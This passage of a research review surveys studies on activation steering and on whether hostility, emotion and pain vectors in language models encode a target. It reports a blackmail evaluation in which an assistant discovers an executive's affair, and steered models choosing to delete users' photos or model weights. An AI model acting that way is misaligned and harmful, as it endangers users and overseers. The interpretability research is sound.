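In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how an unbalanced set of examples affects a vector. For each of ten concepts, they built one vector from examples with the natural mix of topics and another from a set of the same size with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The unbalanced vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction for that topic, and its steering score was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for the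 natural mix. Removing the topic's direction raised the score to 0.583. Each vector was the average for a concept minus the average over all the concepts, so the examples weren't in matched pairs. If they had been, with the same topic imbalance on both sides, any additive effect of the topic would have cancelled.

Similar problems occur elsewhere. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) computes directions for editing images from pairs of text prompts. A direction meant to change age also changes gender if its prompts mostly describe old men. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors computed as the difference of means between a model's successes and failures. If the failures fall mostly on one answer label, the vector also encodes a preference between labels. Similarly,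 a hostility vector could encode a particular group if most of its hostile examples concern that group.

Sadeghi and Becker provide some evidence that matching helps. For sentiment, they found a direction that steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts, as one would expect if unmatched texts had added irrelevant content to the difference of means.

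In a tensor code, however, matching the topic within each pair is not enough to remove it. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a contrastive pair that tells the model to be "very accepting" or "very prejudiced" and then to write about women's rights. Subtracting one from the other would cancel the shared topic in an additive code, but in a tensor code it would leave (prejudiced − accepting) ⊗ women, which is still prejudice about women. To weaken that target, the researcher would have to vary the groups across pairs as well as match them within each pair.

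Siddique and colleagues computed a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias, including racial, gender and age bias. They also used the first principal component of the differences instead of their average. This component is the direction along which the differences are largest, regardless of sign, so targets that cancel in an average need not cancel here. In the last row of the first table, the pairs about Ben and those about Cara give opposite matrices. These average to zero, but their first principal component is a full-strength vector that treats Ben and Cara in opposite ways.

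Finally, many recipes average over all the tokens of a response, not just the word for the attitude. Ben's name can then affect the result even in an additive code, because paired responses that both mention him may do so at different rates. If a hostile response mentions Ben at 4 of its 20 tokens and a friendly one at 1 of 20, the difference between their averages includes 0.15 times the activation for Ben.

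Real difference-of-means vectors contain several things at once. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired activations from unsafe and safe responses and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few reusable components. They found components related to refusing requests inside the "unsafe" vector, and removing them changed the model's behaviour. The same method could be used to search a hostility vector for components that bring out a particular group. It might miss a tensor product, though, because it relies on interpreting each component by steering with it on general instructions, where the relevant group may be absent.

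### A vector from encounters with an outgroup

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, built a vector specifically for hostility. They simulated a town of 25 characters, divided into Group A and Group B, and used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to generate the characters' actions. They wrote 40 short encounters between members of the two groups and used 20 to build the vector. They instructed the model to respond to each encounter with either hostility or calm, discarded responses that didn't fit the instruction, and took the difference between the mean last-token activations for the hostile and calm responses.

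They tested the vector on the other 20 encounters, with no instruction to be hostile. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (friendly) to 5 (threats or violence). The mean rating was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 with the vector added and 1.40 with it subtracted. In one encounter, a member of Group B keeps talking during a film. The unsteered model would politely ask for quiet and perhaps speak to the staff. The steered model would shout at the person, use a taser on them and threaten to kill them.

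The effect on new scenes is large, but only their settings were new. All the sample encounters in the paper address the model as a member of Group A dealing with a member of Group B, and GPT-4o is asked how hostile the response is "toward Group B". An additive code predicts the increase because the scene provides someone to be hostile to. A tensor code also predicts it, because x̄ would be a member of Group B, like the person in the test. The experiment didn't change the target, so it can't distinguish the two codes.

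A few changes to the encounters would show whether the vector contains Group B as its target or a role such as "someone from the other group". The person talking in the cinema could be a fellow member of Group A, or the model could play a member of Group B who is annoyed by someone from Group A. If the vector contains Group B, hostility should rise less in both cases. If it contains the role, hostility should rise less only in the first. A third version could put one talkative person from each group in the cinema, with hostility towards each rated separately.

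Abdurahman and colleagues also projected other text onto the hostility vector. Statements that Group B threatens the character's safety or traditions scored much higher than statements that it doesn't. Their examples mention Group B in both conditions, so the group's name alone can't explain the gap. The score seems to depend on how the character feels about the group, but it remains untested whether feelings about another group would affect it equally.

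Abdurahman and colleagues made two more vectors from such statements by subtracting activations for statements of no threat. One was for threats to safety and resources, the other for threats to values and traditions. Adding the first raised mean hostility only from 1.31 to 1.59, and adding the second raised it only from 1.33 to 1.70. The researchers suggest that steering may have carried over context from the statements and partly overwritten the scene in the prompt. With the safety and resources vector at a much higher strength, the model responded to a scene of a Group B member shopping for groceries by saying that it did not fear for its life.

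This is some evidence that a vector can carry over content from its examples, but not that it encodes a target, because the stray content was about danger and confrontation. Both sides of the contrast mentioned Group B, so if the code were additive, the contrast would have cancelled the group but not the danger. The vectors also differ in that the researchers recorded activations for the hostility vector while the model was generating text, and for the threat vectors while it was reading text.

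### Whom the "evil" vector harms

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which steer a model towards character traits such as sycophancy or evil. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the materials for the evil vector. The definition begins with "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans", so it does specify a victim, but only a very broad one.

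To build the vector, Chen and colleagues used five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions the model reads before a conversation. Each pair had one prompt to elicit evil answers and one to elicit kind and ethical ones. The model answered 20 questions under each prompt, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations over the response tokens for the two kinds of prompt. All five evil prompts refer to harming people, humans or humanity, and all five opposites refer to protecting humans or human wellbeing.

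The prompts share a type of victim, humans, but differ in attitude. If the model uses an additive code, subtracting one set from the other would leave malice with no target. With a tensor code, it would leave (malice − kindness) ⊗ humans, which would affect anyone whose representation includes being human. Either vector should make the model cruel to whichever person a prompt mentions, so ordinary evaluations can't tell them apart. A question about a stray dog could, because a vector with humans as its target should make the model less cruel to the dog than to a lost child.

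The prompts only set up the answers, however. The activations come from the answers, where the victim depends on the question. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who finds a neighbour's wallet full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet, which harms the neighbour and benefits the user. If most of the 20 questions work like this, the average target is closer to "someone the user is dealing with" than to the user.

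*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses the same label for a different victim, the user. It also defines an evil assistant by harm to people in general, but its system prompt for evil answers tells the model to "maximize damage in the user's life", and the opposite prompt tells it to protect the user's wellbeing. In a tensor code, a vector from these answers would have the user as its average target, while in an additive code it would be the same as a vector about neighbours. Researchers could build both vectors in one model and test them on situations like the lost wallet, where an answer that harms the neighbour helps the user. If the code is a tensor product, the two vectors should push the advice in different directions.

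In a related comparison, Moskvoretskii and colleagues built a separate evil vector from each of three kinds of text: descriptions of a character called Alex, dialogues, and stories. They used the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 before any training as an assistant, and tested each vector on all three kinds of text. Steering raised the evil score in all nine combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The vector from stories had its largest effect on dialogues, where it added 25.5 points on a 100-point scale. The vectors therefore aren't specific to one format, but the comparison used the same general trait throughout and didn't systematically vary the victim.

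They also sorted the evil responses used to build their vectors into four types: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in the name of an ideal, and attacks on people who have challenged the attacker. The last two were rare throughout training, so the examples seldom showed a victim who had provoked the attack. In a tensor code that includes the victim's role, a vector built from these examples would do little to make Anna attack Ben for insulting her, even if it made her crueller to people who had done nothing. With additive tags, the insult would still affect whom Anna attacks.

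### Where in the text the activations come from

The source of the activations can matter as much as the choice of examples. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared vectors built from different parts of the same kind of material, while adding them to the model in the same way. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 behaviours, which included mentioning cats, sounding angry and refusing requests. The source text was the instruction and question, the answer, or both. They read the activations either at the last token or as an average over all tokens. A steered response counted as a success if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. The table gives the average success rates, using the best layers and strength for each vector:

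| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for a vector is text that ends just before the answer, when the model has read the instruction and is about to follow it. This text contains no examples of the behaviour, while the weakest source consists entirely of answers that show it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains. Averages over the question and answer also work well, which they explain by noting that a model partway through an angry answer is about to continue it.

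To test this explanation, they estimated a direction from activations just before the answer and removed it from the vectors that included answers. For the vectors from the question and answer together, this lowered success from 0.527 to 0.334 in the Qwen model and from 0.521 to 0.305 in the Gemma model. In 16 tasks where the model has nothing to continue after answering, such as giving a word's opposite, activations from before the answer also worked far better than activations that included it.

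These results affect what the two derivations apply to, though they don't measure whom an angry response is angry at. The additive formula describes the token where an attitude appears in the text. Just before an answer, the model may represent something less specific. In the belief-tracking experiments by Prakash and colleagues, for example, the final token at some layers contained only a reference such as "the first drink". A hostility vector taken from this point might contain "the first person mentioned". If the target comes first in all the examples, averaging would keep that reference, and the vector would direct hostility at whoever is mentioned first in each new scene.

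Ye and colleagues also clean up vectors with a method they call tail subtraction. They take the activation just before the answer and subtract the activation for the same final question without the instruction or examples that call for the behaviour. This removes whatever the question contributes. For averaged vectors in the Gemma model, success rose to 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples.

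For a hostility vector, the final question might describe Ben's insult and ask how Anna responds. Tail subtraction would remove Ben and the rest of the scene if the code uses additive tags, but with a tensor code the subtraction would leave (hostile − default) ⊗ Ben, where "default" is Anna's attitude without the instruction. Researchers who want a vector with no particular target would therefore also need to vary the person in the final question and test the vector on people who weren't in any of the examples.

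## Whose emotion or pain a direction represents

Several recent experiments test whose emotion or pain a vector represents. They concern the person who has the emotion or pain rather than its target, but they still matter for hostility vectors because they show how a direction in the residual stream relates to the people in a text. Some also change the victim of an insult, which comes close to changing the target of hostility.

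### Emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. They recorded activations about two thirds of the way through the layers and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They then removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

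All the emotions share the same topics, so the topics cancel if the code is additive, as does whatever the stories have in common about the character who feels the emotion. The target of the emotion would probably cancel only in part, because hostile stories nearly always need someone to be hostile to, while calm or nostalgic ones often don't. The "hostile" vector may therefore include a general trace of conflict with another person. That person varies from story to story, so the trace should not identify anyone in particular. This is an inference from the study's design and was not measured.

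The vectors respond to meaning, not just emotion words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose changes from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the score for "terrified" rises in the later layers, even on the user's words. The user isn't terrified and the assistant hasn't replied yet, so the score seems to show that fear is relevant to the situation.

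Scores also change from token to token, following the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, which Sofroniew and colleagues call "local". In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, an AI assistant called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair. The score for "desperate" rises sharply at the email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep quiet. It is high again when Alex realizes that Kyle's new restrictions on it will start in seven minutes. The same direction therefore represents first Kyle's desperation and then Alex's.

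Knowing who has an emotion often doesn't tell us what it is directed at. In another transcript, a user wants features that would get young, low-income players to spend more on a game with gambling elements. The anger vector is active while the model reasons about the request and lists the harms, and less active when it refuses. The score doesn't show whether the anger is directed at the user, the company or the practice.

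### Present speaker and other speaker

In many conversations, the user and the assistant express similar emotions, so a high score on an emotion vector could reflect either one's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ, such as one from a user who is sure that weeks of chest pain are nothing to worry about. They compared the scores at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (0.11). The scores at the colon correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than the scores at the end of the message did (0.59). By the colon, the vectors mostly represented the emotion the assistant was about to express rather than the user's.

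For a more systematic test, they had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion at random. Each emotion then has four possible vectors, depending on who has the emotion and whose turns supply the activations:

| Who has the emotion | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The human | Present speaker | Other speaker |
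| The assistant | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors are very similar to each other, and so are the two other-speaker vectors. But a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector for the same emotion are nearly perpendicular. If the model had a direction for "the assistant is angry", the two vectors in the bottom row would be similar. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same vectors. The model seems to represent an emotion as belonging to whoever is speaking, or to the other person in the conversation, rather than to a particular character. The original vectors from stories are closer to the present-speaker vectors.

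A fixed steering vector for hostility in the present speaker affects whoever is speaking, because it specifies the hostile person only by role. Let hostility in the present speaker be (1, 0) and hostility in the other speaker be (0, 1). If Anna is hostile and Ben is calm, the activation is (1, 0) on Anna's turns and (0, 1) on Ben's. Adding (1, 0) at every token gives (2, 0) on Anna's turns and (1, 1) on Ben's, so Ben becomes hostile too.

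When Anna speaks to Ben, the other-speaker direction represents Ben's emotion. It doesn't represent whether Anna is angry at Ben or at her landlord, and the dialogues did not independently vary the target of the speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the other-speaker vectors also seem to contain some of the present speaker's likely reaction to the other's emotion. A reaction to Ben's anger would often be aimed at Ben, so these vectors would be a sensible place to look for a target.

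### Person A and Person B

In a dialogue, the turns mark who has the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios of the form "Person A is X but Person B is Y", each followed by a statement that mentions both people. When the statement refers to a calm friend as "her", for example, the score for "calm" is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stays low. The word "her" contains no emotion, so the model must retrieve it from the earlier sentence, much as it retrieves a person's country or drink in the binding experiments.

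Sentences of this form name no target. The test could add a target by stating that Anna despises Ben and Cara admires Dan, then mentioning Ben again. If the hostility score rises as much at Ben's name as at Anna's, the direction responds to anyone involved in hostility. If it rises only at Anna's name, the direction marks the person who feels the hostility, and the model must store in some other way the fact that Ben is its target.

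Since the emotion reappears only when it is relevant to the text, the researchers also looked for a direction that would represent a character's emotion on all of that character's lines, including ones where the emotion was hidden or irrelevant. They wrote dialogues in five conditions, each beginning with a description of the character's emotion, and trained one probe to choose among 15 emotions, where guessing would be right 7% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 71% when the character expressed the emotion naturally, 76% when the character hid it, 83% when the character discussed other people, and 39% when the topic was neutral.

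Despite these results, the probe did not carry over to ordinary documents. Its scores there were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues think it probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. They suggest that if the model keeps a persistent record of each character's emotion, the record is either nonlinear or spread over the keys and values in the KV cache. One unsuccessful probe can't rule out a linear record, but if their suggestion is right, a vector in the residual stream is unlikely to represent Anna's long-standing grudge against Ben.

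### Replications on open models

Other researchers have repeated parts of this work on models with public weights. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied the same procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which hasn't been trained as an assistant. The 171 emotions were arranged similarly. Their main axis of variation correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), compared with 0.81 in the original study. The result for arousal, or intensity, held only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as a replication.

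van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted emotion vectors from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The valence correlations that van der Ben and colleagues report reach 0.76 and 0.83. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, studied 21 emotions in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Hollowell cites this work as a warning about methods, since differences in implementation alone could reduce the agreement between studies almost to zero.

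Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors reached their highest score on tokens with no emotional meaning of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Checking whose name has the highest score could therefore easily mislead a researcher trying to identify the emotion's holder or target.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the original study on Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors identified the right emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. But when Hong steered the model by adding the vectors to descriptions of activities, its average preference moved in the expected direction for only 3 of 35 emotions.

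*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found axes for valence and arousal in three models from the Llama and Qwen families. It draws on a psychological theory in which these two dimensions describe "core affect", a background state that becomes an emotion once a person attributes it to a cause. On this theory, valence alone, like a mood, has no target. Steering along the valence axis in either direction changed the valence of the model's text by about 0.75 on a five-point scale. As with the summaries that Braun and colleagues steered, the scores don't show whom the added unpleasantness was directed at.

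These replications mostly concern how emotions are arranged relative to one another. Hollowell omits the analyses of the assistant, and Hong does not cover the two-speaker experiments. The evidence for separate present-speaker and other-speaker directions therefore still comes mainly from one closed model.

### A direction for pain

Pain has a holder, but it isn't aimed at anyone. Research on pain can still seem to be about targets, because the target of an insult is often also its victim and the one who feels the pain. These roles can come apart:

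| Event | Holder of hostility | Target of hostility | Victim, who feels the pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna insults Ben to his face | Anna | Ben | Ben |
| Anna secretly despises Ben | Anna | Ben | Nobody |
| Anna steps on Ben's foot by accident | Nobody | Nobody | Ben |
| Anna hurts Ben's brother to get revenge on Ben | Anna | Ben | Ben's brother |

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain, which they define broadly to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other five are controls, most of which share one property with pain, such as fear or a bodily sensation that doesn't hurt. The pain direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the pain sentences and on the controls, with the main directions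 along which the controls vary removed.

They then took 420 short conversations and scored the activation just before the next reply. In 220 of them the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it, threatening to shut it down or giving it tedious work. In 100 the user is suffering, and the other 100 are neutral. The table shows the mean scores, in standard deviations from each model's average over all the conversations:

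| Direction | Harm to the model | Suffering user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

In all 25 models, the pain score was higher for harm to the model than for a suffering user. Conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a migraine or a broken arm, had the lowest pain score of the 21 types, at −1.43. The other three directions responded more strongly to the user's suffering than to harm to the model, so the models did represent the user's situation as bad.

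The conversations in this comparison differ in more than who is harmed. Those that harm the model contain insults and coercion, while those with a suffering user mostly concern grief, illness and shock, so a direction for hostile treatment of anyone could produce a similar gap. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore ran several controls. Pain directions built from word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector whatever its context, produced gaps between −0.44 and +0.30, compared with +1.03 for the language models. Sentences that praised or comforted the model scored −0.03 on average, so addressing the model as "you" can't explain most of the effect.

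In the control most relevant to targets, the user says the same words about themselves, so "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, which is about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. The other half remained even though nobody was attacking the model any more. The change of target may not explain the whole drop, because a user who says such things seems to be suffering, and a suffering user lowers the pain score anyway.

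### The pain of whoever replies next

When a user insults the model, the victim is also the next to speak, so the pain score could represent the pain of the model itself, of the assistant it plays, or of whoever replies next. Tagliabue and colleagues tried to separate these by reversing the roles, so that the assistant said every line and the user was about to reply. Harm to the user now scored +0.46 and the assistant's own suffering scored −0.52, almost the same as before. They also gave the next speaker nine different identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot, and harm to that character always scored between +0.57 and +0.60.

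In another version, the lines belonged to two characters in a book the user was writing. The gap between harm and suffering shrank to 22% of its original size in the median model, while the overall spread of scores shrank by only about half. The model was neither the victim nor one of the speakers, so the result is consistent with the direction representing the pain of whoever replies next. Tagliabue and colleagues call these tests exploratory, partly because a model may not fully adopt an identity given in one line of a prompt.

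In Claude, the scores of present-speaker emotion directions just before a reply largely reflect the emotion in that reply. The model may be about to write something hurt after an insult, while it is probably about to write something caring after hearing about a migraine. This could explain why the pain direction distinguishes the two cases, even if it doesn't represent the model as a particular individual.

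Steering also leaves open whose pain the vector represents. When the researchers added the pain vector to neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", models described themselves as worthless or as failures, but the prompt had already specified "I" as the person with the feeling. With the same vector, base models, which have no training as assistants, sometimes switched to the second person and attacked somebody else, writing lines such as "you don't deserve anything".

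In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) asked steered models about their own state and, separately, about the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. At about the steering strength used in the original study, models named pain in themselves in at most 1.9% of trials. At two and a half times that strength, Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of the passage. Most reports at this strength didn't follow the requested format, so another model had to label them. This makes the comparison rough, but it gives no sign that the vector means "my pain" rather than just "pain". The result differed for fear in Qwen2.5-7B, which named it in 37.2% of reports about itself but in 7.5% of judgements of the passage.

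Tagliabue and colleagues also let steered models choose between two buttons. They had first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they could have feelings, because otherwise the larger ones rarely engaged with the task. One button did nothing, and the other caused some harm. The table gives the share of trials in which Qwen 2.5 32B chose the harmful button:

| Harm | No steering | Random vector | Pain vector |
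|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights | 0% | 21% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights | 5% | 21% | 75% |

The button's description determined the victim each time, and the vector made the model more willing to harm all three. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, so its greater willingness to harm the victims doesn't mean that it was hostile to them. In a similar task with a different harm, Ferrara found that the order of the buttons also mattered. Qwen2.5-32B deleted the user's files in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the deletion button first and in 9.4% when it described that button second.

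### The dispute over first-person pain

Ferrara describes a public release by a developer called maxvision, a version of Qwen3.5-4B with the pain direction removed from its weights. According to maxvision, pain directions from first-person and third-person sentences are nearly the same, and insults to the model don't register on the direction. If so, the direction represents pain as a topic, whoever has it, rather than the model's own pain.

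Ferrara tested both claims on three other models. The cosine between the first-person and third-person directions was 0.73 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.67 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-32B. Most of what the directions detect is therefore pain in general, and a probe trained on sentences in one grammatical person worked well on the other. But the directions are not identical, since at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

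The score can depend on who is in pain even if the directions for first-person and third-person pain have a cosine of 1. For example, if first-person pain moves the activation by (2, 0) and third-person pain moves it by (1, 0), the directions are identical but the scores differ. Ferrara found that first-person pain raised the score about twice as much as third-person pain in all three models, when each was compared with control sentences in the same grammatical person. This difference was much larger than the effect of the pronoun alone.

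The projection claim therefore seems true for the holder of pain, at least in simple sentences. But with a single score, we can't tell whether a higher value reflects more intense pain or the speaker's own pain. If Anna is speaking and her pain counts double, pain of strength 2 in Anna and pain of strength 4 in Ben both give a score of 4.

To test the claim about insults, Ferrara used 20 insults and threats in three settings. The user says the words to the assistant, plans to say them to a coworker, or reports hearing them from a partner. Each score is relative to neutral requests in the same setting. At the late layers that Ferrara used first, insults to the assistant scored 4.1 to 9.7 standard deviations above neutral. The same words scored even higher when they were aimed at the coworker or the user.

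Tagliabue told Ferrara that the original comparison used middle layers. Ferrara then rebuilt the direction at every layer and counted the layers where harm to the assistant scored clearly higher than harm to either person:

| Model | Layers where harm to the assistant scored highest | Result at the middle layer Tagliabue named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 of 64 | Assistant and coworker about equal |
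| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 28 | Assistant highest |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 32 | Assistant and coworker about equal |

In Qwen2.5-32B, 11 of the 15 layers are between layers 8 and 19. Harm to the coworker or the user scored higher in most layers from the middle of each network onward.

Both sets of results could be correct, because the studies made different comparisons. Tagliabue and colleagues mainly compared a mistreated model with a suffering user, while Ferrara compared an insulted model with an insulted person. A direction that responds to hostile treatment of anyone could score higher for the model in the first comparison and show no consistent difference in the second. The drop in the self-insult control is evidence that the score also depends on who the victim is, at least where Tagliabue and colleagues took their readings.

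Ferrara's test has its own weaknesses. It uses one wording for each setting, and the partner's insult has already happened, while the coworker's is still to come. A threat to lock someone away is also more serious for a person than for software, so identical words don't describe equal harm. The evidence that the direction favours harm to the model depends on the layer and the comparison, and is weaker than the evidence that it favours first-person pain.

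### The missing test for hostility

None of these experiments holds the hostile person fixed, changes the target and measures the effect on a vector built for hostility. Two of them contain text suitable for this, but they used it mainly to study pain. In the self-insult control, the user is contemptuous in both versions, and the target changes from the model to the user. In Ferrara's test, the user is hostile towards both the assistant and the coworker.

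However, Tagliabue and colleagues also scored the self-insults on their direction for negative emotion, which comes mainly from sentences about anger and disgust. Changing the target from the model to the user lowered this score by only 0.10 to 0.14, or about a tenth of its rise above the neutral conversations, while the pain score lost about half of its rise. The score on the direction closest to hostility therefore depended little on whether the user despised the model or themselves.

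An additive code would predict this, but so would a direction that only detects unpleasant text. The readings also come from just before the reply, where the score may reflect the next speaker's emotion instead of the user's contempt. Self-contempt is also an awkward test case because the holder and the target are the same person. Ferrara's sentences to the assistant and the coworker avoid that problem. A researcher could score them along a hostility direction at the insult, then steer with that direction in a scene with two possible targets.

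## How the place of steering supplies a target

A researcher may be able to make a model hostile to a waiter by adding a general hostility vector only while the model processes the words about the waiter. This is called *local steering*. *Global steering* adds the vector throughout a text or a reply, so the target of the hostility depends on the surrounding text. Researchers have used local steering to change which activities, tasks and imaginary places a model prefers, but not yet to give one character an attitude to another.

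### How position can replace a tag

Suppose a model reads a passage about each of two places, K7 and M2, and then has to choose between them. Attention brings information from both passages to the point where the model answers. Let each place's score be the projection of that information onto a direction for liking, and let the model pick the higher score. A researcher now adds a vector that raises a score by 2:

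| Where the researcher adds the vector | Score of K7 | Score of M2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 3 | M2 |
| K7's passage | 4 | 3 | K7 |
| M2's passage | 2 | 5 | M2 |
| Both passages | 4 | 5 | M2 |

The vector is the same in each row and contains nothing about either place, so only its position determines which place gains. If the model uses binding IDs, the activations in K7's passage already contain K7's tag, and a vector added there ends up next to that tag. Global steering raises both scores equally, so it cancels out of the comparison, although it could still change the tone of the answer. In a real model the cancellation would only be approximate, because later layers are nonlinear.

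The added vector reaches later tokens through the KV cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cached keys and values directly, just once, instead of adding a vector at every step. It reports that this is enough to give small models a different style of reasoning.

### Hostility at the words for an activity

Sofroniew and colleagues applied their emotion vectors locally in a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model 4,032 questions, which covered every pair of activities in both orders. They then used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

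They then split the activities in half and steered only one half, adding an emotion vector at the words for each activity, scaled to half the average size of the activations there. The "hostile" vector lowered the scores of the steered activities by 303 points on average, and the "blissful" vector raised them by 212. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started level with another would win about 15% of their comparisons after losing 303 points, and about 77% after gaining 212.

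The vectors came from stories about people, so they are unlikely to contain anything about formatting tables. The position of the edit determined which activities the model preferred less after steering. The score along the "hostile" direction predicted the model's preferences about equally well at all the layers tested, but steering strongly changed those preferences only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in those layers may select the preferred option based on how pleasant the emotion represented at its words is.

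An Elo score is weak evidence of the attitude behind a choice, so Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to describe activities while they steered at the activity's words. At a strength of 0.3, the model under the "blissful" vector described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Under the "hostile" vector, its description was contemptuous of people who explain science in simple terms. At 0.5, the replies under the "hostile" vector no longer described the activity and instead insulted "you", in one case as "a pathetic little worm".

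So local steering didn't keep the hostility on the activity. Once the activity had faded from the reply, the hostility shifted to the other party in the conversation, much as Broad's bad mood settles on the first suitable object. Sofroniew and colleagues note that strong steering may confuse the model about what it is reading. That may also have happened in the preference test, which used the same strength of 0.5. Confusion alone can't explain the test's results, since the two vectors moved the scores in opposite directions, but the drop of 303 points may not measure hostility to an activity the model represented clearly.

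### Two meaningless zones

Activities have merits of their own, and steering may change how a model reads them. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) avoids both problems by using targets with no meaning and keeping the text fixed. Its vector is for valence, or pleasantness, rather than for one emotion. To compute it, Berg and Kaiser averaged the activations for short first-person passages about contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, then subtracted the average for passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. The passages cover subjects from a failed login to a coming storm, so no particular target recurs.

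The main experiment has four steps:

1. The model "visits" two zones with labels such as K7 and M2, which Berg and Kaiser draw at random from a list of 12. It visits each zone six times and writes a few sentences per visit, with no steering.
2. The model processes the finished text again from the beginning. This time Berg and Kaiser add the valence vector, but only during the visits to one of the zones, which they choose at random.
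3. They switch the steering off and ask in which zone the model would like to continue.
4. They repeat the question after the model has processed the same text with no steering at all, and compare the answers.

They measure the preference for the steered zone as a margin, the difference between the logarithms of the two zones' probabilities:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The effect of steering is the change in the margin m between steps 3 and 4. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with positive steering. The model chose the same zone both times, but the odds in favour of that zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The text the model had read was identical both times, so the difference must come from the KV cache.

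Over 160 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, the margin rose steadily as the steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive. Berg and Kaiser found a robust effect of this kind in five of seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B), but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Gemma seemed to avoid the steered zone more as the steering grew stronger, whether positive or negative.

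In another version, Berg and Kaiser steered the model while it was writing about one zone. Under negative steering, it wrote about oppressive silence and flickering lights, and these passages affected its later choice even when it reread them without steering. The cache added an effect about as large as in the fixed-text version. When the model was steered negatively while rereading cheerful passages about a zone, the effect of the cache could outweigh that of the text and reverse the model's preference.

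### Ruling out simpler explanations

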